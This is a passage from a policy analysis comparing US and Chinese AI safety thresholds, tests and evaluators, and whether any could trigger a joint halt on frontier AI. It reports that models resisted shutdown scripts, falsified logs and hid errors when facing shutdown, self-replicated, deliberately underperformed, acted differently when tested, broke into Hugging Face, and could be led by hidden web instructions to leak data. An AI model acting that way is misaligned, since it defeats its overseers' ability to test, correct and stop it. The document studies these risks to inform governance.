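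The same month, CnAISDA presented a slightly expanded version with more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. In February 2026, thirteen companies signed separate commitments on agents.

The record on international commitments is worse. At the Seoul AI summit of 2024, developers from several countries promised, among other things, to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name Zhipu, may now be moving towards compliance through its work with Concordia AI. But SemiAnalysis found that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, so outsiders still have very little to check.

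Chinese developers mostly treat safety as compliance with government rules, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Several people they met at the conference argued that American chip restrictions make this worse, because companies short of computing power will test less thoroughly. Companies that want more chips have an obvious reason to make this argument, but long agent tests do use a lot of computing power, and a company that has to ration it may well put training first.

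### Is anyone clearly in charge?

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing on the planned AI talks between the two governments, concluded in mid-2026 that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". It said this was because the bodies that can test models have no authority to give orders, while those with that authority lack the specialists to test frontier models.

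The response in early 2026 to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread rapidly in China, shows how this works. MIIT issued a warning through its vulnerability database on February 5. In mid-March, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a safety manual. TC260 drafted a guide, and the AI Industry Alliance tested cloud platforms. The agencies reacted within weeks and reached a large audience, but they mostly gave advice, and no single agency was responsible for deciding whether the product was too dangerous to use.

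Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to having the expertise needed to test frontier models. It trains large models itself, so its staff know how to examine a model's internal workings and how developers can accidentally spoil a test. But Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. It also competes with some of the developers it might judge, and its director chairs the group that writes the standards.

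Some Chinese experts see a similar gap. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that the industry had no authoritative, unified system of safety tests and that different organisations' results were hard to compare. According to AI Safety in China, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argued that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models and proposed a permanent centre to assess them.

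The strongest counterargument is that China may not need a single evaluator. Paul Triolo, who wrote the safety chapter of the conference report, suggested that foreigners who asked where China's AI safety institute was were perhaps asking the wrong question. He described a deliberate division of labour in which Shanghai builds much of the testing technology and institutes in Beijing work out which risks matter. One of these, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work on *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks. China also governs semiconductors and biotechnology through overlapping institutions.

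A network can supply expertise, but it doesn't determine who must act on a bad result. If Shanghai AI Laboratory placed an unreleased model in its red zone, it could warn the developer, the CAC or MIIT, but no public rule specifies which of them would have to order a halt. Triolo himself wrote that the remaining challenge is to combine these strengths into a trusted national capability for independent evaluation. The Asia Society's judgment therefore still seems right, at least based on public information.

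The gap has narrowed somewhat since August. AI Safety in China reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, and TC260 released Framework 3.0 the same month. Developers have also shown some restraint. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot limited Kimi's use for cyberattack, and ByteDance set up a new safety department. None of these reports describes a new duty to submit frontier models to an outside tester.

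One of the testers could plausibly gain real authority in two ways. WG9 could turn the laboratory's tests into a national standard, which the CAC could then apply when a company files a new model. China's new export controls on AI, which AI Safety in China analysed in October, might also create a role for a tester. If the controls depend on how capable a model is, officials will need someone to measure its capability, although the purpose would be to keep valuable technology in China rather than to stop a dangerous training run.

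## Which shared risks have a threshold, a test and a tester in both countries?

None of the three shared risks, cyberattack, weapons misuse and loss of control, has a threshold, a test and a tester in both countries. The United States has all three for cyberattack, but the threshold is secret and developers take part voluntarily. China hasn't published an official measurement for cyberattack, and neither government has published one for weapons misuse or loss of control.

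The table answers the five questions for each risk, based on the rules as they stood in early December 2026. It leaves out voluntary tests by laboratories and companies. "State law" means California's SB 53; similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in 2027.

| Risk and country | Measurement | Value that is too much | Who must test | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, US | Classified benchmark | Secret | Developer, under state law | NSA director for the federal label, developer for state law | The label; steps in the developer's own framework |
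| Cyberattack, China | None | None | Nobody | Nobody | Incident reports after an attack |
| Weapons, US | None | None | Developer, under state law | Developer | Steps in its own framework |
| Weapons, China | None | None | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Loss of control, US | None | None | Developer, under state law | Developer | Steps in its own framework; reports of some incidents |
| Loss of control, China | None | None | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |

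The American rows have more entries mainly because state law requires large developers to assess all three risks, though it lets them choose the tests and the passing mark.

Most of the Chinese cells are empty because TC260's frameworks, which name the risks, are only advisory, and the compulsory release test is mainly about content. In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 called for "establishing an AI safety assessment system". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature everywhere, including China. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), Chinese authorities began building an official safety benchmark in July 2026, but it addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

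The United States also has a newer voluntary arrangement that touches all three risks. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The internal controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is part of what people mean by loss of control.

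The commitment contains no scores. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. Duball (2026) reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitment. Audit quality could also vary widely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that would still work if someone tried to deceive the auditor. It found that even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

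### Cyberattack

Cyberattack is the easiest of the three to measure, because a tester can build a network, let a model attack it and see whether the model gets in. Leading American developers also broadly agree on what to look for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found two thresholds in most company policies. The first is reached when a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second when a model can carry out a whole attack without human help.

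The wording of the thresholds still varies a lot. One of Meta's thresholds is automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice, for example with every patch installed. A tester could turn this into a pass-or-fail exercise. Kimi K3's one complete attack in ten attempts would probably not meet this threshold, because the simulated network was weakly defended. Google DeepMind's threshold is that a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which a tester can't apply without first estimating the harm.

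The Frontier Model Forum also found that company policies generally have no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. That may be reasonable for a company that worries mostly about amateurs and criminals among its customers. But the two governments would worry at least as much about each other's intelligence services, and a model that gives a novice little help might still save an expert team months of work.

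#### Why the Chinese cells are empty

Chinese law mostly deals with attacks and software flaws, and barely covers a model's hacking ability. Li Qiang, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, set out the relevant laws in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a Tsinghua University collection on AI misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. Several of these laws require incident reports, and in 2025 the CAC issued detailed reporting rules with a guide to grading incidents. The operator of an affected network must report a serious incident within one to four hours, depending on the kind of organisation. These laws and rules don't require developers to check beforehand whether their models could cause such an incident.

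The two countries also have different rules for the flaws that a model finds. Under Chinese regulations from 2021, a company must report flaws in its own network products to MIIT within two days, and nobody may give an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. In Executive Order 14409, the White House called for a clearinghouse in which companies voluntarily work with the government to find and repair flaws. A joint cyber test would therefore probably have to leave out unrepaired flaws, which would make it less realistic.

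American developers face legal consequences after an attack. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including through AI agents. OpenAI is also facing a class-action lawsuit over its models' attack on Hugging Face, Duball reported. The risk of being sued may make developers more careful, but a court acts only after someone has been harmed.

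### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

Both countries belong to the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, so they already agree on much of the harm they want to prevent. Measuring how much a model contributes to that harm is much harder. Testers can't ethically or legally ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they rely on substitutes such as knowledge questions and harmless laboratory tasks. The measurement cells are empty for both countries because neither government has decided how to turn such results into a threshold.

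In the same collection, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes that several companies added safeguards to new models released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would significantly help novices develop biological weapons. A government could apply the same rule and treat a model as above the threshold until tests show otherwise, but neither country requires this.

#### Testing by the US Energy Department

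Nuclear weapon designs are secret by law in the United States, so a private tester often can't judge whether a model's answer is correct. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has staff who can make that judgment. In 2024 it began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a classified environment to see whether the model would reveal dangerous nuclear information.

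In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter it had developed with the NNSA. In early tests, the filter distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy. It is a useful safeguard, but its accuracy is little evidence of how much the model knows.

Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, told the Energy Department to develop tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats. No developer currently has to submit its models to the department. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require testing there, but Congress hasn't passed it. Testing AI models for nuclear threats jointly with China would face another obstacle, because American officials couldn't legally share the secret information they use to grade the models' answers.

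#### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets dangerous advice from a model still needs materials. Companies that make synthetic DNA can stop some attempts by checking who the customer is and comparing each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins. Xiao describes a 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, in which three AI models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from commercially available DNA. Screening becomes more important as models get better at giving such advice.

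American screening rules apply to buyers with federal money. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that screen their orders. The minimum sequence length for screening was to be 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, falling to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025 Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the office missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan that July again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen orders.

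AI policy lacks an exact number like the 50-nucleotide limit, which triggers a check on a DNA order but has no effect on the model that gave the advice. A buyer without federal funding could also look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

#### Chinese biosecurity law

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. It classifies biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk, and organisations need approval or registration for high-risk and medium-risk research. Individuals may not buy or hold equipment or biological agents on an official control list. A mandatory national standard, GB 19489, sets safety requirements for laboratories that work with dangerous organisms.

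Li lists the Biosecurity Law among the laws that China uses to reduce AI misuse, but it regulates research and materials. A company that trains a general chatbot isn't doing biotechnology research in any ordinary sense, so it doesn't have to place the model in one of the three levels. A company that trains a model to design new proteins might find it harder to argue that it is exempt. China also doesn't appear to have a nationwide rule requiring DNA suppliers to screen every order.

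Xiao proposes that a model's abilities should determine how its developer releases it. Developers could openly publish models with general reasoning or programming skills but would restrict any model with proven weapons-related abilities. If China adopted the idea, the empty "what follows" cell in China's weapons row could be filled, but officials would still need a test that could prove a model has those abilities.

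### Loss of human control

The official wording varies more for loss of control than for the other two risks. The current federal order doesn't mention it. SB 53 refers to a model that evades its developer or user, while the September commitment refers to unintended access to technical systems. In version 3.0, TC260 made "preventing loss of control" one of its five principles and asked in the preface whether self-improving AI might develop faster than people can foresee or control. Testers can check whether a model evades its developer, but no test of a single model can answer TC260's question, because it is about the pace of the whole field.

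#### Self-replication

The most concrete indicator researchers have proposed is self-replication, in which a model makes a working copy of itself on another machine. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that one of Meta's Llama models had done this in 50 percent of trials and one of Alibaba's Qwen models in 90 percent. They concluded that both had already crossed a red line.

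Other testers were much less alarmed. In April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published a test that divides self-replication into steps, such as obtaining the weights, renting computers and staying undetected. The best model did well on many steps, but the institute did not consider it a credible threat. Shanghai AI Laboratory later put most models it tested in its green zone for self-replication.

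These results don't necessarily contradict each other. The Fudan researchers told the models to copy themselves and gave them tools and a machine with few obstacles. A model that escaped on its own would also have to get past identity checks, pay for servers and avoid the people trying to shut it down. Before two governments could agree on a numerical threshold, they would have to agree on how many of these obstacles a test should include.

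#### Deception and resistance to shutdown

Tests of a model's behavior also depend heavily on the instructions it gets. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, tested whether OpenAI's o3 would interfere with a script that was about to shut it down. The model interfered in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction about shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. Under a threshold of 10 percent, the same model would have been classed as dangerous in the first version of the test and acceptable in the second.

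Chinese researchers have found high rates too. AI Safety in China summarised a study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile that put ten leading models in situations where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Some falsified logs and hid errors when faced with possible shutdown. A government that set a 10 percent limit on this test would presumably have to halt most of the market, so it would either choose an easier test or ignore the result.

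A low score isn't very reassuring either. Another study, from Fudan University, found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing as legitimate behavior. The measured rate could therefore fall as models become more dangerous, because testers would catch fewer cases. Cyber tests have a milder form of this problem because, although a model can deliberately fail a hacking task, it can't succeed at one without the skill.

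Official testers have sometimes avoided the subject of loss of control. CAICT's benchmark originally covered topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". Its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, according to ChinAI. Version 2.0 has since added loss of control.

#### Why agreement is hardest here

Both the politics and the measurement are difficult. In the Tsinghua collection, Zheng Lefeng argues that China and the United States can cooperate against misuse by non-state groups because both fear the same attackers and the subject is fairly technical. Loss of control involves no shared attacker, because the danger comes from the most capable models of each country's own leading companies. A strict threshold would therefore stop the projects that each government most wants to succeed.

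The two countries might more easily agree on a test of the controls around a model. TC260's report on AI agents includes limits on an agent's scope and autonomy, and ways for people to intervene. It also proposes a standard for testing agent security. Inspectors could, for example, check whether a stop command ends all of an agent's work within a minute, and both countries could repeat the check. This would cover only part of the risk, because a model that behaved well during the inspection might still try to get around the command later.

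### One model under both systems

Suppose two companies, one in California and one in Beijing, each train a general-purpose model with 2×10^26 operations, and both models turn out to be very good at hacking. Each company has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, keeps the weights private and plans to offer its model to the public in its own country. On a cluster that performs 4×10^19 useful operations per second, each training run takes about 58 days.

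| Stage | Owed in California | Owed in Beijing | Outside test required by law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A published safety framework | Review by an ethics committee, and by experts if the project is high-risk | In neither |
| During training | Compliance with the framework; reports of certain incidents | Lawful training data; reports of serious network incidents | In neither |
| Internal use | Risk assessments, with summaries for the state | No test or filing | In neither |
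| Public release | A published report on the model and its risks | A safety assessment and filing with the CAC | In Beijing, but not for hacking |

#### Before training

The run passes California's threshold of 10^26 operations after about 29 days, but the company's duties begin earlier because SB 53 covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to use that much compute. The company needs a published framework, but it doesn't need permission to start training and doesn't have to tell the state that it has started.

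The Beijing company has no compute threshold to consider, but it may face more scrutiny at this stage. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions issued final measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they go ahead. AI Safety in China reported that certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. A company can use outside service centres for these reviews, but the same centre may not do both reviews for one project.

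A public chatbot could trigger the second review because of its influence on public opinion rather than its hacking skill. The draft measures of August 2025 listed three kinds of high-risk project: systems that merge humans and machines, models that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety or health risks. The final measures were largely in line with the draft. Whatever the trigger, the experts would review a plan, because there is no model to test yet.

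#### During training

Suppose on day 40 the partly trained model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's servers. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is far below $1 billion. In California, the developer would probably have to report this only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls and the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. In Beijing, the affected company might have to report a serious enough incident within hours. Neither developer would have to stop training or let an outsider test the model.

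If the California company had signed the September commitment, its promised controls would cover the training run, and an outside auditor would assess them at some point. China may add rules for this stage. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of November press reports, describes planned standards that would cover AI systems from development onwards, but the reports gave no numbers or date.

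#### Internal use

After training, the California company might let its own engineers use the model for months before releasing it. This stage is risky if the model is good at hacking, because it may work with real company systems before the company has finished its safeguards. The company must assess the catastrophic risk from this internal use as its framework promises, and send the state regular summaries. It may also ask for a federal cyber assessment, but doesn't have to.

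The Beijing company has even fewer obligations, because it does not have to test or file anything until it offers the model to the public. Other laws still apply if the model damages someone's network.

#### Public release

The California company publishes its risk summary and may say in it that no outside evaluator took part. Federal officials would very likely ask for the voluntary 30-day review of a model this good at hacking, and the company might find it hard to refuse.

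The Beijing company has to pass the content test, and officials also try the model themselves. This is the only outside check of a model that the law requires in either country. The officials may spend weeks asking about political history and never test whether the model can attack a network. If they found that it could hack well, they could keep it offline until the company changed it, but no public rule sets a hacking score at which they must.

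## Could either country's thresholds and tests serve as the trigger for a joint halt?

No existing threshold or test in either country could trigger a joint halt, in which the United States and China both stop some agreed activity, such as training the largest models. A joint halt would need a trigger condition that each government can check. The two countries' leaders met three times in 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they haven't announced any such condition.

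### The argument

1. Each government will halt only if it can check that the agreed condition has come about.
2. To check a condition, both governments need something to measure, a value that counts as too much, and a tester whose result they both accept.
3. None of the risks that both countries name (cyberattack, weapons misuse and loss of control) has all of these in both countries.
4. So none of these risk categories can yet trigger a joint halt.

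#### Would a government halt without being able to check?

States sometimes sign agreements they can't check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The United States could tolerate the risk of cheating because it had already given up its own biological weapons. Both governments would give up much more by stopping work on AI. President Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

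A simple model shows how much confidence a government would need. Suppose it gains B if both sides halt, and loses L if it halts while the other side carries on. If p is the probability that the other side really halts, then halting is better than a world in which nobody halts when

pB > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (B + L)

If falling behind would be four times as bad as a joint halt would be good, the government needs to be more than 80 percent sure that the other side will halt too. If the two are equal, 50 percent is enough. The model understates how sure a government needs to be, because it leaves out what that government could gain by carrying on while the other side halts.

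A government that feared catastrophe enough could therefore halt even with weak checks, so the first premise need not always hold. It does seem to hold for both governments at the moment. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

#### Does the condition have to be a test result?

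The second premise would be too strong if "measure" meant only a test of a model, because an event could also serve as the condition for a halt. For example, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, people could tell without a benchmark that something had gone wrong.

The two governments would still have to decide how serious an event must be to trigger a halt, and who establishes what happened. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's own logs. OpenAI confirmed the break-in, but a company would have a strong reason to call such an event an ordinary software fault if it expected confirmation to shut down its country's whole industry. A trigger based on events would therefore also need a cutoff for severity and a judge both governments accept, so the premise holds in this looser form.

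#### Is the gap real, and will it last?

The risk-by-risk comparison of the two countries supports the third premise. The American cyber benchmark comes closest to a trigger, but its threshold is secret, and a model that crosses it only receives a label. According to Asia Society, each country also needs a body that can define thresholds, evaluate models and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement, and neither has one.

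This is also the premise most likely to become false. Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years to produce working arrangements, and either government could publish its own threshold much sooner. The argument rules out using the shared risk names as triggers now, but it doesn't rule out a joint halt.

### Can governments act on judgment alone?

The US government can halt the use of a model on its own. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without naming a score that the models had failed. Companies can also slow their own development. ABC News reported that in September Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back his company's development.

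All of these people controlled what they were deciding about. The Commerce Department had power over Anthropic but not DeepSeek, and Chinese officials would have had little reason to copy a decision based on evidence they hadn't seen.

If the United States told China that a classified test had found the newest models too dangerous and that both countries should stop, China would have to judge whether the Americans were really alarmed or wanted to preserve an American lead. The United States would have the same doubt about a Chinese warning. A shared condition for halting is useful mainly because it lets each side assess such a warning without trusting the other's motives.

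The two countries' leaders could still use their own judgment to agree on a halt after an accident that alarmed them both. This might work, but it is a poor plan because they would have to settle what to stop, for how long and how to check it while the danger was unfolding.

### Would a vague condition be easier to agree on?

The record suggests that it would. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Asia Society in mid-2026 called the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Two years later Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither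 side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Vague wording was good enough in these cases because the governments gave up little by agreeing to it. Neither wanted a machine to launch nuclear missiles anyway. A halt would require each government to stop something it very much wants to continue, so each would interpret every doubtful case in its own favour.

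A vague rule can still work within one country because somebody has the authority to interpret it. If California and a developer disagree about whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", a court can decide, but no court can settle such a disagreement between the United States and China.

The United States and China could instead create a joint body to apply a general principle, such as "human control", to individual models. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar body in 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides discussed disputes about their arms control agreements. This is probably the best argument for leaving the terms vague, but the body would need specialists who can judge a model and officials who can commit their governments.

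### Would developers stay just below a precise condition?

Some developers would stop just below a threshold, as they can with the US threshold of 10^26 operations. This is less of a problem if the threshold measures the right thing, because a developer that stops just short of a dangerous level of hacking skill has done what the threshold was for. The bigger problems are a measure that is a poor guide to danger, an inaccurate test, and a model or developer that hides some of the model's ability.

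Setting the trigger a margin below the dangerous score can compensate for inaccurate tests. Suppose experts think a model becomes too dangerous at a score of 50 on a hacking test, and repeated tests of the same model scatter around its true score with a standard deviation of 4 points. A trigger at 50 would miss a model whose true score is 50 half the time. A trigger at 43.4 (50 − 1.645 × 4) would miss it only 5 percent of the time. But the lower trigger would cause more false alarms, since a model with a true score of 40 would set it off about 20 percent of the time.

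A single government can also respond to gaming as it happens by questioning the developer, adding a test or changing the threshold. Two governments would have to negotiate each change, and each would suspect that the other's amendment was aimed at its own companies. A joint trigger should therefore have a wider margin from the start, and probably more than one measure.

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for a precise threshold that was hard to measure. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons. American experts had to estimate the size of Soviet tests from distant seismic signals, and could be off by a factor of about two. The United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations for years. In 1988 each side brought its own instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The treaty came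 into force in 1990, 16 years after the two countries agreed on the limit.

### What tests can't yet tell two governments

#### Secret benchmarks

According to Asia Society, the American cyber benchmark is classified partly because its thresholds might reveal what the United States can do in cyber attack and defence. The White House hasn't even published the accompanying framework, so it seems very unlikely to give Chinese officials the test itself.

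The two governments could compare their tests without sharing them. Leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so American and Chinese testers could each run the same ten open-weight models on their own secret tasks and exchange only the rankings or the pass and fail results. If the results matched closely, each side would have some reason to trust the other's next result. The 1988 measurements served roughly the same purpose for nuclear tests. Two governments can assess a model together, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3 in July, but those two are close allies and share intelligence.

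If each country keeps its own test, an agreement also needs a rule for cases where the results differ. Suppose that each test catches a truly dangerous model 80 percent of the time, wrongly flags a harmless one 5 percent of the time, and makes its errors independently of the other test:

| Rule for a halt | Chance of catching a dangerous model | Chance of at least one false alarm in ten harmless models |
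|---|---|---|
| Both tests must flag the model | 64% | 2.5% |
| Either test is enough | 96% | 64% |

Neither rule is attractive. The first misses more than a third of dangerous models and lets either government veto a halt. The second would probably stop the industry by mistake within the first ten models, and it would let either government halt the other's companies by failing one of their models. In practice the two tests' errors won't be independent, because a dangerous model that passes one test will often pass the other. A second test would therefore add less protection than the table suggests.

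#### Tests that understate capability

A low score can mean that the model lacks a skill, that the tester didn't try hard enough or spend enough on each attempt, or that the model held back.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by Britain's AI Security Institute, one team trained some of five models to do worse on certain tests than they could. A second team, which didn't know which models these were, could not reliably identify them. Methods that relied only on a model's answers failed against one that convincingly imitated a weaker model.

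Some extra training on the test tasks did bring out the hidden skill. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that had no hidden skill, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less for a trigger than for an accusation, because the tester only needs to know what the model can do. But the tester would need permission to retrain the model. OpenAI is unlikely to let a Chinese laboratory retrain its best unreleased model, and Alibaba is unlikely to let the NSA retrain its own.

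#### Models that behave differently when tested

Loss of control depends on how a model tends to behave as well as what it is able to do, so testers need it to behave as it would in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) tested whether models can tell a test from real use, with 1,000 samples from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a test as more test-like than a real conversation 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92.

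Models also behave differently when they recognize a test. In 2025 OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research found that models were less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they reasoned that they were in a test. TC260 raised the same problem in Framework 3.0, so experts in both countries know about it, but that doesn't give them a test that avoids it.

A high rate of bad behavior in a test is still informative, because a model is unlikely to appear more dangerous than it is, but a low rate is weak evidence of safety. A loss-of-control test could therefore help trigger a halt, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that no halt is needed or that one can end.

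#### Tests that come at release

A halt to training needs a warning during training, but the 30-day American review and the Chinese filing test both come when a developer is preparing to release a model. The British and American results on Kimi K3 came even later, a week after the model's release.

Testers could instead examine saved copies of the model while it trains, for example each time the compute used doubles. In the earlier example of a 58-day run of 2×10^26 operations, they could examine copies after about 7, 14 and 29 days (at 2.5×10^25, 5×10^25 and 10^26 operations), and then the finished model.

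If each round of tests took a week and training continued in the meantime, the run would be at about 1.2×10^26 operations when the day 29 result arrived. The developer could pause for each round, but its expensive chips would stand idle for three weeks in total. The partly trained copies would also lack most of the later training that makes a model good at long tasks, so their scores would probably be too low. These are reasons for a wide margin. Both governments would still need access to the laboratory during the run.

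### Which triggers have people proposed?

The proposals differ mostly in what somebody would have to measure.

| Proposed trigger | What someone must measure | Who could do it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Chips, and the operations they perform | Inspectors at data centres | Compute is a rough guide to danger |
| Scientists' red lines | What a model can do, and sometimes what it tries to do | Expert testers with access to the model | Several of the lines have no agreed test |
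| Suspension of risky experiments | The purpose and danger of a research project | Reviewers inside the laboratory | Someone has to define "risky" |
| Serious incident | What happened, and how bad it was | Investigators with access to the logs | The harm may already have occurred |

#### Compute caps

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of groups of more than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips from 2022) or the equivalent in other chips.

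The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen of them, running at 40 percent of that speed, would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A developer would therefore struggle to break the ban with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring, unless it secretly linked several such clusters.

This kind of limit avoids nearly all the problems with tests. Inspectors can act before a run ends, without having to see a secret benchmark or guess whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Chip counts and electricity use would also help them check that a halt was holding, which no model test can do.

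But the cap is very low. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3×10^24 operations in 2024, so the draft treaty would have banned it. Both countries would have to stop building models as large as some they have already built, which makes this more of a standing ban than a trigger. A milder version could set a higher cap and stop new runs only after some warning sign. It would be easier to accept, but the countries would again need a way to recognise the sign.

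A cap would also require China to let foreigners count its chips while the United States is trying to limit its supply. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the leaders' November meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reported. Chinese officials could reasonably fear that an inspector's chip count would help the United States design the next restriction.

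#### Red lines from scientists

Chinese and Western scientists have already drafted a list of red lines together. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and others agreed on five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
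- substantially help someone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out a cyberattack by itself that causes serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

The cyberattack line is the easiest to turn into a trigger, once testers agree on how well defended the simulated network must be. The self-copying line also has tests, although experts disagree about how realistic they are. The line on an AI "unduly" increasing its power is much harder to turn into a trigger, because testers would have to judge which increases are improper.

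The other lines depend on the one about misleading people, because if a model could reliably fool its testers, passing the weapons test would be very weak evidence that it had not crossed the weapons line. But a model that had fully crossed the line on misleading people would also be the most likely to pass the test for misleading people.

Respected people in both countries have signed these red lines, but neither government has adopted them as a condition for a halt. They are probably best seen as a list of the tests that joint research should develop first.

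#### Suspending risky experiments

A report from the World Internet Conference, which runs China's yearly internet summit in Wuzhen, calls for suspending risky experiments. This would apply to research rather than release, so it fits the purpose of a halt better than China's filing test does. It could apply before there is a finished model to test, for example to an attempt to let a model improve its own successor.

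To use the idea as a joint trigger, the two governments would need a list of experiments and someone inside the laboratory to recognise them. Training a model to write better training code might be routine engineering in one company and the start of runaway self-improvement in another, and an outsider counting chips couldn't tell which it was. China already makes companies set up ethics committees to review projects in advance, and such committees might do the initial screening. But they belong to the companies or to service centres that the companies hire, so the other government would have little reason to rely on them.

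#### Serious incidents

The planned incident channel suggests a trigger based on actual incidents, which would not require predicting danger from a benchmark. For instance, the two governments could agree that if a model escapes its developer's network and runs on outside servers for more than a day, the developer would stop training until investigators from both countries have seen the logs.

An incident trigger would work badly for the worst harms, since a successful biological attack would set it off far too late. It suits smaller failures that warn of larger ones. The example above would also stop one developer instead of two national industries, which might make it easier to accept as a first step. However, developers might report fewer incidents if each report could stop their work.

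### What the two governments discussed in 2026

The leaders had little to build on. American and Chinese officials had held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the choice of participants, who were diplomats and security officials without technical capacity or authority over frontier models.

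#### The May summit

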